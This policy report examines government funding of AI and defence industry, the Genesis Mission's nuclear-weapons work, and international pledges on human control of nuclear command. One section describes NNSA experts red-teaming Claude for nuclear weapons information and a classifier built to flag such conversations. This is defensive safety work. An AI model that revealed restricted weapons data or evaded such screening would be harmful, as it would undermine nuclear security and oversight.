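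To buy new technology faster, the Pentagon uses "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the normal purchasing rules. It can pay for a prototype and, if it succeeds, order production without a new competition. Its 2025 agreements with Anthropic and other AI laboratories took this form.

Governments can compel production as well as encourage it. The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders. Congress must renew this power periodically. The power is fairly simple to apply to chips or electrical transformers. For an AI model, it might give the military priority access to computing power, but it is much less clear that it could force a company to retrain the model or remove its limits.

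Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and the Energy Department has large sites and existing power lines. In July 2025 the department selected four sites for private AI data centres and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The last three once made material for nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge and Savannah River still do weapons work. Private developers would pay for most of the construction, while the government would provide the land and try to speed up permits.

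### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, is a much larger purchase. The Pentagon wants an initial capability by summer 2028 and the full system by 2035, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Golden Dome Update* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that officials are seeking out commercial technology companies and trying new ways of buying from them. Software is central to the plan because an interceptor in orbit would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines were still burning. People could probably supervise such a system but not approve every shot.

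The cost of Golden Dome is uncertain. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts it at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that space-based interceptors account for more than half of the CBO figure. The two estimates differ partly because CBO costed its own notional design, based on Trump's executive order, and included two decades of operation. *Golden Dome Tracker* (Host, 2026) mentions a possible value of up to $3.6 trillion.

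That design has several thousand satellites and 35 regional sites for stopping hypersonic and cruise missiles, but CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm it and that some missiles would get through (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The system might still worry a rival that expects to have few missiles left after a first strike.

How the Pentagon funds Golden Dome also affects how well Congress can oversee it. In 2025 Congress passed a special budget bill that gave the programme nearly $25 billion, which the Pentagon can spend over several years. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through the same kind of bill but only $398 million through the normal annual process, so about 98 percent of the request would bypass the yearly spending bills. Senate appropriators objected, and their bill would provide about $9.8 billion through ordinary accounts and require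 an independent cost estimate within 90 days. The programme says its command-and-control software "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but it has released few details.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has the most direct links to nuclear weapons. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Energy Department, which leads the mission, funds physics and energy research and also maintains the country's nuclear warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

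More than 15 federal agencies are contributing to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July the Energy Department announced 278 awards worth up to $5 billion in total, an average of about $18 million each if it spends the full amount. Skinner reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19.

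Companies matter more to Genesis as suppliers. A presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) lists new laboratory computers built in partnership with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. In October the department added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One will use AI to design chips that can work in space and under heavy radiation. Such chips would be useful for scientific instruments, and military satellites and missiles need them too.

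It is unclear how much of the money is new. Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Zhang that his office was not diverting research funds to Genesis, contrary to some reports. Representative Deborah Ross supports the mission but warned that it would suffer from other cuts, including a proposed 7 percent reduction in the department's science budget for fiscal 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

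Seven of the Genesis Mission's 26 official challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material or finding signs of smuggling in satellite images. Others support the arsenal. For these, AI would search decades of weapons-test records, some handwritten, and help run experiments that x-ray mock weapon materials as they implode. It would also speed up the handover from weapons designers to production teams. IFP, a think tank that supports faster scientific progress, summarises one of the mission's goals as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons".

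None of this would give AI a role in a launch decision. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told the magazine that nobody was proposing one, and he sees AI as the next step in a long history of computing at the weapons laboratories. Two of the challenges seem riskiest. One would combine sensor data with intelligence to detect a nuclear or radiological attack, and the false report about the Chinese ship showed how a chatbot can go wrong when it combines sources. The other would use AI in safety planning at hazardous facilities, partly to speed up production, so a mistake could hurt workers. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL* warns of an "oversight gap" at Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories. The Alliance is a campaign group, but much of the work is classified, so outsiders would have trouble checking either its claim or the government's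 reassurances.

The weapons laboratories were using commercial models before Genesis began. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. That July, Livermore announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to its staff. A model that helps physicists write simulation code may be about as useful for warheads as for fusion reactors.

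### Screening models for nuclear knowledge

Unlike other secrets, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is "restricted data" under the US Atomic Energy Act from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. This is true even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar information, and no higher court ever ruled on the principle.

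The law makes it hard for AI companies to test whether a model reveals classified designs. Staff who don't know the designs cannot tell whether the model has revealed one, and a test that produced one might create a secret they have no right to possess.

Anthropic let experts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) try to get Claude to reveal dangerous nuclear information. The tests began in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After about a year, Anthropic says, NNSA gave it a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy or medicine.

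Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into types. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains that the company trained and tested it on artificial prompts, which avoided sharing users' conversations with the government or the underlying secrets with Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96 percent accurate. Anthropic has since deployed it on real traffic, says early results are good, and plans to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

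As with missile warnings, an accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms, because dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The flags could still be useful if the company has a good second check, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of a user's intentions.

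It is also uncertain how much danger the classifier prevents. The basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without help from AI models. The hardest step is usually obtaining enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A model might still save a weapons programme time by solving engineering problems, and a classifier is a small burden compared with that risk. But it protects only models that a company runs itself, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifier.

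### Reactors and enriched uranium

Technology companies are investing in nuclear power to supply their data centres. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner shut the reactor in 2019 and will restart it. Google and Amazon have backed companies developing smaller reactors. These projects will not help much with this decade's electricity shortage, since most new designs won't produce power until the 2030s.

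The government has also become a partner in the nuclear industry. In October 2025 it agreed to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors, and the partners named data centres among the customers for the power. Reader Supported News' *$10 Billion and Counting* reports that if Westinghouse's value reaches $30 billion, the government can require it to sell shares to the public and has the right to buy a fifth of the new company. Genesis also addresses power supply. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two weapons laboratories will lead 13 projects in areas that include nuclear fuel and fusion.

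More reactors will need more enriched uranium, and Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment in the United States. Some of the money is for fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which many of the smaller reactors need but ordinary reactors don't. This is below the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, but reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. If AI companies' demand makes such fuel common, more countries may want to produce it, and inspectors will have more sites to watch. AI is only one of several reasons for the new demand, and the reactors may prove too expensive to build in large numbers.

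### Military-civil fusion and the European Defence Fund

China has pursued a shared civilian and military technology base for longer and more openly than the United States. President Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has chaired a Communist Party commission that oversees it. Local governments and state funds invest in companies whose products might serve the armed forces. The third phase of China's main chip fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the US CHIPS Act's manufacturing subsidies. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder.

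The US government now owns shares in chipmakers, a practice it long criticised in China. But Intel's investors can sue over the government's stake and obtain internal documents. That is hard to imagine in China, where the Communist Party has many ways to influence a company besides owning shares. China's military-civil fusion is also incomplete, as state-owned arms makers still dominate major weapons programmes and private companies have struggled with licences and secrecy rules.

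The European Defence Fund is smaller than the American programmes, but it attaches a condition that they generally lack. It has a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 and pays for joint research and development by companies in several member states. Its founding regulation bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of human targets. The restriction is fairly narrow, because it doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people, and a government can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money. But it shows that a funder can refuse to pay for a particular use of AI without giving up military research.

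### Does public money give governments leverage over safety?

The Intel deal is a poor example of how a government that pays for an industry should, in principle, be able to demand safer products in return. The government agreed to take no board seat or special information rights, and to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim or share profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant. The two remaining conditions serve industrial or military goals. Roytburg reports that about a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon chip programme. The government can also buy another 5 percent of Intel cheaply if the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its manufacturing business.

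The lawsuit suggests that Washington had plenty of leverage over Intel but used it to get shares. A chipmaker also has limited control over what people do with its chips. Safety conditions would matter more for the companies that train frontier models, but those companies rely less on public money. A Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million is small compared with what a leading laboratory earns from its other customers.

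Officials have found other ways to influence the laboratories. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, without offering a subsidy, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret talks on safety measures with companies that wanted to keep their federal contracts, which is some evidence that government business gives officials leverage. Lawmakers criticised the approach as "ad-hoc". The government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models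 remains hidden* reports that the White House has not published it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the companies agreed to anything demanding.

NNSA's work with Anthropic, to which the government contributed classified knowledge, is probably the best example of public support improving safety. But the cooperation is fragile. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with no obvious exception for the people who test them for nuclear risks. A court later blocked the order.

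If the government owned shares in AI companies, it could find them harder to regulate. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points out that the idea raises questions about regulatory conflicts. A government that delayed an unsafe model would lower the value of its own shares. The US government's Intel stake had grown from $8.9 billion to about $42 billion by July 2026, so stakes in AI companies could be large enough to influence its decisions.

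### Does dependence on a few suppliers weaken oversight?

A government that can't replace a supplier may hesitate to punish it. This seems most likely with chips, because a new factory takes years to build and Intel has no American rival at the leading edge. Whether it applies to AI models is less clear. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic in 2026 and had agreements with several other suppliers within months, which suggests it depended less on any one laboratory than many people had assumed.

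Oversight of the government's investments is weak. Roytburg found no single public list of the shareholdings, and budget documents don't record the rise in Intel's value. Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel when it funded the 2008 bank rescue, but the current portfolio has neither. Information about military AI contracts is also hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

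The main causes of this secrecy seem to be gaps in the law and the way officials chose to make the deals. The government's dependence on the companies does not explain most of it. The investment in Intel, the hardest company to replace, is the best documented because Intel must file reports with the securities regulator. The government's stakes in small private companies are the most obscure, although it could manage without most of those companies.

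Older defence industries also show that a government can inspect a supplier it depends on. Only one American shipyard builds aircraft carriers, yet Pentagon staff work inside it. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Defense Contract Management Agency places inspectors in weapons factories, while AI developers largely police themselves. It calls for independent examiners inside the AI companies, modelled on those at large banks and nuclear power plants. Congress could make such access a condition of military contracts without the government owning shares in the companies. The examiners would need technical expertise, however, and the laboratories compete hard for people who have it.

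## What have states agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear forces. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have joined international statements that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred other governments have asked every nuclear-armed state to make the same promise. These statements are not legally binding, and outsiders cannot check whether a state is keeping its word. The statements also differ in scope, which partly explains why none of the four supported a UN resolution on the subject in December 2025.

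### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise in 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a speech to a UN committee on 31 October, repeated the promise for all three countries. Britain and the United States had new governments by then, so the promise has survived some political change.

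The word "informing" extends the pledge to software that assesses a warning or drafts options, as it does in the American posture review of the same year. But the pledge covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical. "Involvement" also requires little, since an officer who reads a machine's summary and passes it on is involved.

In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government recorded this in its own summary of the meeting, but they signed nothing. Russia has not made a comparable pledge.

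The US–China statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could let AI judge whether an attack was under way, choose targets and recommend a response, and still keep to the wording as long as a person made the final choice. Neither government has to report to the other or allow inspections of its software.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

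States have also negotiated broader texts on military AI, adding and removing references to nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That version included the human control pledge in nearly the same words the United States had used with Britain and France. The final version, which the United States issued with other governments that November, omitted the pledge.

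More than 50 states, not including China or Russia, have endorsed the final declaration, which lists good practices for any military AI. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their systems, test them, train users to guard against automation bias, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system if it behaves in unintended ways. These practices would all be useful in a nuclear command centre, but no endorsing state has specifically promised to apply them there, and the declaration has no inspectors or reporting system.

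The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM:

| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

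The Call to Action was mostly a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and restored the nuclear pledge, in the broad form that includes "informing" a decision. China did not endorse the blueprint but accepted the narrower wording with Biden two months later. This suggests that Beijing was willing to accept human control of the launch decision but not to make commitments about the work leading up to it, although it may have had other objections to the blueprint.

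The loss of US support in 2026 probably had more to do with the Trump administration's policy than with the text. By then the administration had turned against most international rules for AI, as its votes at the UN a few months earlier had shown.

### Resolution 80/23, clause by clause

Mexico drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), after consultations that began in July 2025. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three, India, China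 and Pakistan, abstained.

The full text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has nine introductory paragraphs and four operative ones. The introductory paragraphs describe the danger better. In them, the Assembly worries that AI could cause "induced distortions in decision-making environments and shortened action and response windows", a concern close to those raised by the false alarms and experiments described earlier. The Assembly also lists technical weaknesses such as hallucinations and vulnerability to intrusion.

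That list is less careful, because it refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". Automation bias is mainly a problem in the people who use a system, and better training data would not fix it. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate objected that the wording seemed to mix general digital risks with ones specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

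The introduction also mentions the US–China statement and the British and French promise to keep humans involved in "informing and executing" decisions. It does not attribute that broader promise to the United States, although American diplomats had joined the speech repeating it a month earlier.

Paragraph 1 contains the central demand, that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. Although the text says "demands", the General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members. The paragraph applies to every nuclear-armed state and to every part of NC3, including the sensors. It doesn't define "control" or "oversight", so a strict reading might rule out satellites that recognise missile plumes automatically, as American satellites have done since the 1970s, while a loose reading would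 allow almost any system with a supervisor.

**Paragraph 2** is more specific. The Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". "Operationalizing" means a government would have to explain how it keeps control, so a one-line promise wouldn't be enough. The Assembly also invites states to tell "relevant forums" about these measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold whatever it likes.

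It is also not entirely clear which states paragraph 2 addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five that tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the Assembly used the term that way, it made no request of India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Of the five, Russia has most clearly "not yet done so".

Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which could eventually supply the missing definitions. It creates no new body for this work and leaves it to existing disarmament forums. Mexico told delegates that the resolution would cost nothing and set up no new process. That made it easier to support, but it also left nobody in particular responsible for progress. Paragraph 4 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

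The operative paragraphs do not restrict AI in warning, targeting or decision support as long as humans keep control and oversight. A state could comply fully with the resolution and still give its leaders the distorted picture that the introduction warns about.

### Why states that accept human control voted against it

In their joint speech, Britain, France and the United States gave one reason for opposing the resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They have a point, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a state has dismantled its weapons. It does not mention that AI could reject false alarms or detect a failing sensor, which is the main safety argument for putting AI into NC3.

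However, several governments shared this complaint without voting no. Australia said the text needed more balance but voted yes to signal a demand for human control and more openness about nuclear policy. Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. A lack of balance therefore seems too minor to explain why three countries voted no when they had already promised most of what the resolution demanded.

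The wording offers a more likely explanation. The four main texts ask humans to control quite different things:

| Text | What humans should control | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Britain, France, United States |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China, United States |
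| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems | None |
| Ban treaty parties' declaration, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | None |

A state can accept control over critical actions and still hesitate over a demand that covers the whole system, especially if it is also urged to publish how its controls work. This is only an inference, since the three governments did not make this argument, but it fits their behaviour better than the reason they gave.

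In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate argued that discussion of AI in nuclear forces belongs within wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among the states that have the weapons. He also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what AI is or what human control means. He expected any commitment made without those definitions to be speculative and open to many interpretations.

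The argument about definitions is good, and it applies equally to the other powers' pledges. But it is a better reason to start defining the terms than to vote against a text that asks states to define them. The argument about the forum is harder to answer. Only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, and they would have to carry out any safeguard. But the rest of the world would also suffer from a nuclear war, and talks among only the nuclear powers have produced little on AI so far.

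China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani, who analysed the vote in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Pakistan objected instead that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in running their systems and in what they disclose. Its concern about other risks makes sense because it worries about Indian conventional missiles landing near its nuclear command centres, a threat that a resolution on NC3 software would not address.

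Egypt supported the resolution but complained that it had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. If that account is right, Mexico's concessions won no votes from the nuclear-weapon states they were meant to persuade. The concessions may have helped with other states, since Switzerland praised the revised text as more focused and balanced.

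### The wider votes on military AI

On the same day, the Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Britain and France had opposed the nuclear text but did not oppose this one, so they seem to have objected specifically to UN scrutiny of nuclear command.

The American objection was broader. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the U.S. delegation this time warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That is a strong claim about a resolution whose main practical result was a three-day meeting, though the diplomats may have been thinking about what such meetings could lead to.

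The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on military AI and its implications for international security, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The organisers called it an "informal exchange", and its purpose was to share views, not to negotiate.

Some cooperation continues less visibly. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it. The United States and Russia are apparently willing to fund research on the subject even though they oppose resolutions on it. In October the centre announced a forum on military AI that would include companies as well as governments, though ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes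 Geiss as vague about what the forum would do.

Autonomous weapons have been on the UN's agenda for much longer. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on them passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were again among the opponents. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

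These majorities have not produced a treaty, because the Assembly's resolutions are not binding and the negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention's 128 parties can agree on binding rules, but only by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the convention's conference in November 2026 to start negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

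Even a successful treaty would probably do little about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The convention deals with conventional weapons, and the talks concern systems that choose and attack targets by themselves. A model that misreads a radar track or ranks a president's options does neither. Diplomats could still use an agreed definition of human control in nuclear talks and answer part of Russia's objection with it.

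### How human control fell out of the NPT draft

The NPT's 2026 review conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, looked like a good place to turn the scattered pledges into a shared commitment. Russia and China are parties to the treaty, as are Britain, France, the United States and nearly all the states without nuclear weapons. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons in his first draft of the final document. The draft also covered measures against related risks, including "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" and interference with command and control.

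The fourth revision no longer included either passage, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). On this subject, it kept only a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. But it included more than the first draft on crisis communications and contacts between armed forces, which might also help prevent an accidental war.

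It is unclear which governments objected to the human control language, and the UN's account does not name any. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together "to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft, but it does not list AI among them. The five are the likely objectors as a group, but we can only guess which of them objected. Russia had argued against such language at the UN the previous autumn, but Britain, France and the United States had opposed Mexico's resolution too, and any of the five could have given up the sentence in exchange for something it wanted more. Viet may also have cut it himself to shorten the text, which shrank from 13 pages to 8.

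Cutting the sentence on human control made no practical difference, because the conference did not adopt the document. The conference failed over Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks. Viet did not put the document forward for adoption, and the next review conference is in 2031.

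The episode is still discouraging because four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted human control of nuclear use in some form. A sentence based on the US–China wording should have been relatively easy for them to agree on. Either one of them no longer wanted to repeat its promise in a document that all parties to the treaty would adopt, or none of them thought the sentence was worth defending.

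### The incident channel and the ban treaty parties

A more practical proposal surfaced in September 2026. The United States and China would set up an AI safety alert system to tell each other about AI problems that could threaten national security. ABC News still described the system as a proposal on 20 October. Its value would depend on details such as whether it covers military systems and which official has to respond to an alert.

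Unlike the pledges, such a channel would give a government a way to act while an incident is still unfolding. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, American commanders could have used a channel to ask Beijing about the cargo before they prepared to board. But they didn't know that a chatbot had invented the nuclear components, so they would have had no AI incident to report. Had they known, they would have cancelled the operation, and they might have preferred not to tell China how close they had come to boarding. The channel would work best for failures that the other side can already see, such as a drone that strays across a border, because staying silent would then look worse than explaining.

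The most recent international statement came from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, they warned that putting AI into nuclear command or early warning could make these weapons more dangerous, and asked nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The explicit mention of early warning is useful because AI used there could mislead a leader without making any decision itself.

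All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers. Together with the 75 parties, that makes 147 of the UN's 193 members. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that the conference influenced the nuclear powers anyway, citing a new British inquiry concerning veterans of nuclear tests and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. The timing gives her claim some support, but both measures deal with harm from past tests, and changing how a nuclear force handles its warnings would be much harder for a government.

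### A new norm, or a ban on what nobody planned?

Optimists see these texts as the early stages of a norm, a standard of behaviour that states follow because others expect them to. RSIS's Mennesson and Harjani argue that resolution 80/23 creates expectations about responsible conduct and gives states a place to keep discussing them. They also argue that the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear powers suggests even a non-binding text can matter, since those states apparently wanted to guard against it.

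Voting against the General Assembly resolution on AI may not mean that these states feared it much. Such votes have few consequences for a nuclear power, and these states often cast them. In their joint speech explaining their disagreements with a long list of nuclear resolutions, Britain, France and the United States spent three sentences on the one about AI.

The optimists have better evidence in what governments have said outside votes. China made its 2024 statement after the United States had asked for one. India abstained on resolution 80/23, but Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament expressed the same basic conviction, that human judgement must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. The Trump administration has dropped many of its predecessor's AI policies but kept the one on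 human control of nuclear decisions. The Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions would turn part of the pledge into American law.

Sceptics reply that governments are promising not to do something they never intended to do. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to want a machine to make launch decisions. Meanwhile, AI is entering the work around those decisions, which the narrower texts do not cover. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech, Kimball quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing large amounts of data. Kimball warns that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and final decisions. The US–China statement would not cover any of this. The 2022 pledge might, but only if Washington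 considers the analysis "critical", and nobody outside the government can tell whether it does.

The sceptics are probably right for now, since none of these texts seems to have made a government cancel or redesign a system. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step still limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Support has also weakened, as the United States has left the REAIM consensus and the NPT draft has lost its sentence on human control.

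A state might still be tempted to build a nuclear launch system that needs no human decision, even if none has planned one. Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without a crew. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more credible, which might appeal to a state that came to doubt its second-strike capability. It makes sense to seek promises not to build such a system before any government wants one, because a government that already wanted one would be much less likely to promise. A leader could break the promise in secret, but would have to hide the system from his own officials and allies as well as his enemies, and a secret system would be useless for making threats.

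An older declaration suggests how much to expect from such agreements. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five NPT nuclear powers jointly repeated the sentence in January 2022, and it stayed in every revision of the 2026 draft that dropped human control. It has plainly become a norm for what states say. Seven weeks after the five repeated it, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The sentence did not stop the threats, but it gave other governments, including some friendly to Moscow, agreed language for objecting to them.

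The human control pledges could be useful in a similar way, especially if governments asked precise questions about them. Allies could ask the United States whether "informing" a decision includes the data analysis at Strategic Command, and the United States could ask China whether its promise covers the assessment of a warning. If any of the nine nuclear-armed states published the kind of policy that paragraph 2 of the resolution requests, explaining how it keeps humans in control, that would be much stronger evidence of a norm than another UN vote.

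## What would human control of nuclear weapons require in practice?

A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not ensure that this person knows where the information came from, can question it, and has the time and authority to stop the process. Several organisations have proposed safeguards for this, from labels on AI-written reports to a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch. Most would cost little compared with the systems they protect, but a rival could verify very few of them.

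### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself under the watch of a person who can stop it. An example of the second is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor interrupts it. No government is known to want this arrangement for launching nuclear weapons, but it is normal in the software used to produce warnings, which discards large numbers of readings without a person's approval.

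The two arrangements can become hard to tell apart in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that automation bias can turn a decision-maker into a mere observer. For example, an officer who has approved 500 correct assessments may approve the next one without reading it.

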